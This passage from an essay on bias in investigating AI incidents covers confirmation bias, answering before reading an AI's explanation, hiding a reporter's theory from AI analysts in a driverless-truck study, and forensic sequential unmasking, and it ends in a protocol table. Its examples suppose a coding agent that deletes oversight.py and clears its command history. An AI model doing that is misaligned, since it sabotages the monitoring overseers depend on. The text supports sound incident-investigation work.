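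Suppose the coding agent deleted a file called *oversight.py*. The engineer could ask whether she would still suspect sabotage if the file had been called *logger.py*. If not, her suspicion may rest more on the name than on what the agent did. She can also try a counterfactual edit, renaming the file and rerunning the agent to see whether it still deletes the file.

A related strategy, called "consider the opposite", does have experimental support. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to discount evidence that conflicted with their views. If the deletions stop when the engineer removes the request for speed, she could ask herself whether she would have called the test flawed had they continued.

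Training may also help. Morewedge and colleagues found that one session of an interactive video game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. The game measured players' bias, explained it with examples, and gave them practice and personal feedback. Neither experiment involved diagnosing an incident, but an investigator can try the question in a minute and the game in one session.

### Answering before the AI does

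An investigator who reads an AI assistant's explanation before forming her own can't know what she would have thought without it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants were asked to make meals lower in carbohydrates with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked.

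These designs, which the researchers called cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thought. The study predates modern chatbots, whose explanations are longer and more persuasive.

A year later, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to answering first in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer protected them from the AI's frame, but it also seems to have made them less willing to question their first reading.

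Answering before the AI also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors answered alone first but often gave up a correct answer when the AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether its opinion came before or after their own.

It still makes sense for an investigator to write down her explanation before reading the assistant's, because the record shows where an idea came from. If she writes "probably confused" and the assistant independently reaches the same conclusion from the log, their agreement is some evidence for it. Her agreement adds little if she has already read the assistant's answer. To avoid becoming too attached to her first explanation, she can record two, along with the result that would make her switch. No experiment has tested whether this addition helps.

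### Separating the symptoms from the reporter's theory

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tried to keep one person's theory from dominating an AI investigation of problems with driverless mining trucks, without discarding the theory. Volvo's engineers often begin with a short ticket that describes a problem and sometimes suggests a cause. In early trials, a single AI agent focused too heavily on these suggestions and settled too quickly on the first plausible explanation.

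In one system for investigating truck problems, an AI first rewrites the ticket as a neutral list of symptoms and stores any suspected cause separately. Other tools then condense the truck's recording into a timeline. Several AI analysts study the symptoms and timeline in separate sessions, each using a different method. For every explanation they propose, they must list at least one piece of evidence against it or state that they found none. Only one analyst sees the theory of the person who filed the ticket, and it must look for evidence both for and against that theory. A final stage merges similar explanations and ranks them, giving more weight to those that several analysts reached.

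The researchers compared this multi-agent system with a single agent using the same model and tools on 12 past incidents with known fixes. The multi-agent system included the faulty file in its top three explanations in 10 cases, and the single agent did so in 8. A typical run cost $8.69 with several agents and $0.94 with one. Six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, and three of those cases illustrate the benefits and limits of separating it.

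A truck was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp that represented a dangerous drop, but it sometimes drove onto the ramp. The person who filed the ticket noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the truck checked for impassable ground only below a certain speed, so briefly speeding had turned that check off. All three of the single agent's explanations repeated the reporter's theory. In the multi-agent system, an analyst that had never seen the theory found the real cause. It could do so only because the neutral description kept the fact that the truck was speeding and removed just the claim about why that mattered.

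In another incident, the analyst that examined the reporter's theory produced an explanation that both of the study's experts gave the highest possible score. No other analyst found it, so the researchers would have lost their best explanation if they had deleted the theory.

During a safety test, a truck dumped its load even though its trailer was leaning too far. The reporter wrongly suspected the unloading spot. While looking for evidence against that theory, the assigned analyst noticed that restarting the truck's task had also reset a safety check, which then reported a safe angle long enough for the truck to finish dumping. Three analysts without access to the theory found the same fault.

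The speeding case also exposed a weakness of rewarding agreement. The system ranked the right cause third because only one analyst had found it. Rewarding agreement across pooled agent runs has the same weakness.

Seegers and colleagues never ran their system with the theory visible to everyone, so the study can't isolate the effect of hiding it. The two setups also differed in budget, prompts and number of analysts, and the gap of two cases out of 12 could be due to chance. A theory clearly misled the single agent in only one case. The explanations were also hard to judge. One expert accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, and the other did so in only four.

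Separating the theory still looks worthwhile, because it adds only one agent run for each ticket that contains a theory. Recognizing a theory is the difficult part. "The agent tried to hide the deletion" sounds like an observation but includes a motive. A neutral version would be "the agent deleted the file and then cleared the command history". An AI can draft this description, but a person should check it against the log, because every later analyst will rely on the description.

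### Controlling the order of evidence in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they compare a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one. If an examiner looks at the suspect's print first, she may start to see its features in the smudge. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to be a match years earlier. The experts didn't recognize the prints and believed they came from a famous case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their earlier judgment.

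Dror and other researchers recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print by itself and records which features she can see and how sure she is before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise her notes afterward but must record what she changed and when. Facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, stay hidden from her. Experiments provide stronger evidence that context can bias examiners than that the whole procedure makes them more accurate.

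Volvo's system hides the theory from most analysts for the entire investigation, whereas sequential unmasking eventually shows one person all the relevant evidence, in a fixed order. Volvo's approach suits AI investigators, because a company can run as many separate sessions as it needs, and a theory doesn't spread from one session to another unless someone passes it on. Sequential unmasking is more practical for a human investigator, who usually has to know everything in the end.

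Both approaches require someone to decide what is relevant before anyone knows the answer. A forensic laboratory can give this job to a case manager who doesn't examine the prints. The decision is harder in an AI investigation, because a strange file name or an odd remark by a user may turn out to be the cause. Delaying the release of such details is therefore safer than withholding them for good.

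### A protocol for people and AI systems

The steps below combine the parts of these procedures that seem most useful. Nobody has tested the combination, and the tests of individual steps come from other fields. "Tested in part" means an experiment or comparison covered something close to the step, and "inferred" means the step rests on reasoning from evidence in earlier sections.

| Step | Who does it | Support |
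|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the transcript, files and model version. Rewrite the alert as plain observations and store any theory separately. | An AI drafts the description, and a person checks it against the log. | Tested in part: separating the theory was one element of the truck system. Saving the materials is inferred. |
| 2. Read some of the raw log. Write down a leading explanation, a rival, and a result that would change your mind. | The lead investigator, before reading any AI explanation. | Tested in part: answering first reduces agreement with AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. The rest is inferred. |
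| 3. Propose explanations from the neutral description. Weigh the original theory in a separate session. | Several AI sessions, preferably using models from different developers. | Tested in part in the truck study. Using different developers is inferred. |
| 4. Choose tests for which the explanations predict different results. Record the predictions, then run the tests. | An AI suggests and runs tests, and the investigator approves the predictions first. | Inferred. |
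| 5. Group evidence that comes from the same source, then weigh it for and against each explanation. | An AI looks for duplicates, and the investigator does the weighing. | Inferred. The ACH trials count against using only contradictory evidence. |
| 6. Show the observations and test results to a newcomer without revealing the team's conclusion. | A person from another team, with a new AI session as a supplement. | Tested in part: Woods saw outsiders catch misdiagnoses in simulations, but without a comparison group. |
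| 7. Collect separate probability estimates and average them. List every surviving explanation in the report. | Two or three people who have not yet discussed their estimates. | Tested in part: averaging reduced analysts' errors. The reporting rule is inferred. |

For a minor incident, an engineer could do the first, second and fourth steps in an afternoon. Bringing in the newcomer and collecting the separate estimates take up other people's time, so a company might reserve those steps for cases where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, such as before withdrawing a model or declaring it safe.

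The third step could easily produce more explanations than anyone can test. The investigator should finish testing one before moving to the next, rather than jump among them as Rudolph's vagabonding residents did. She should start with explanations that are likely or would be dangerous if true. The rest should stay on the list, marked as untested, so that nobody later assumes the team has ruled them out.
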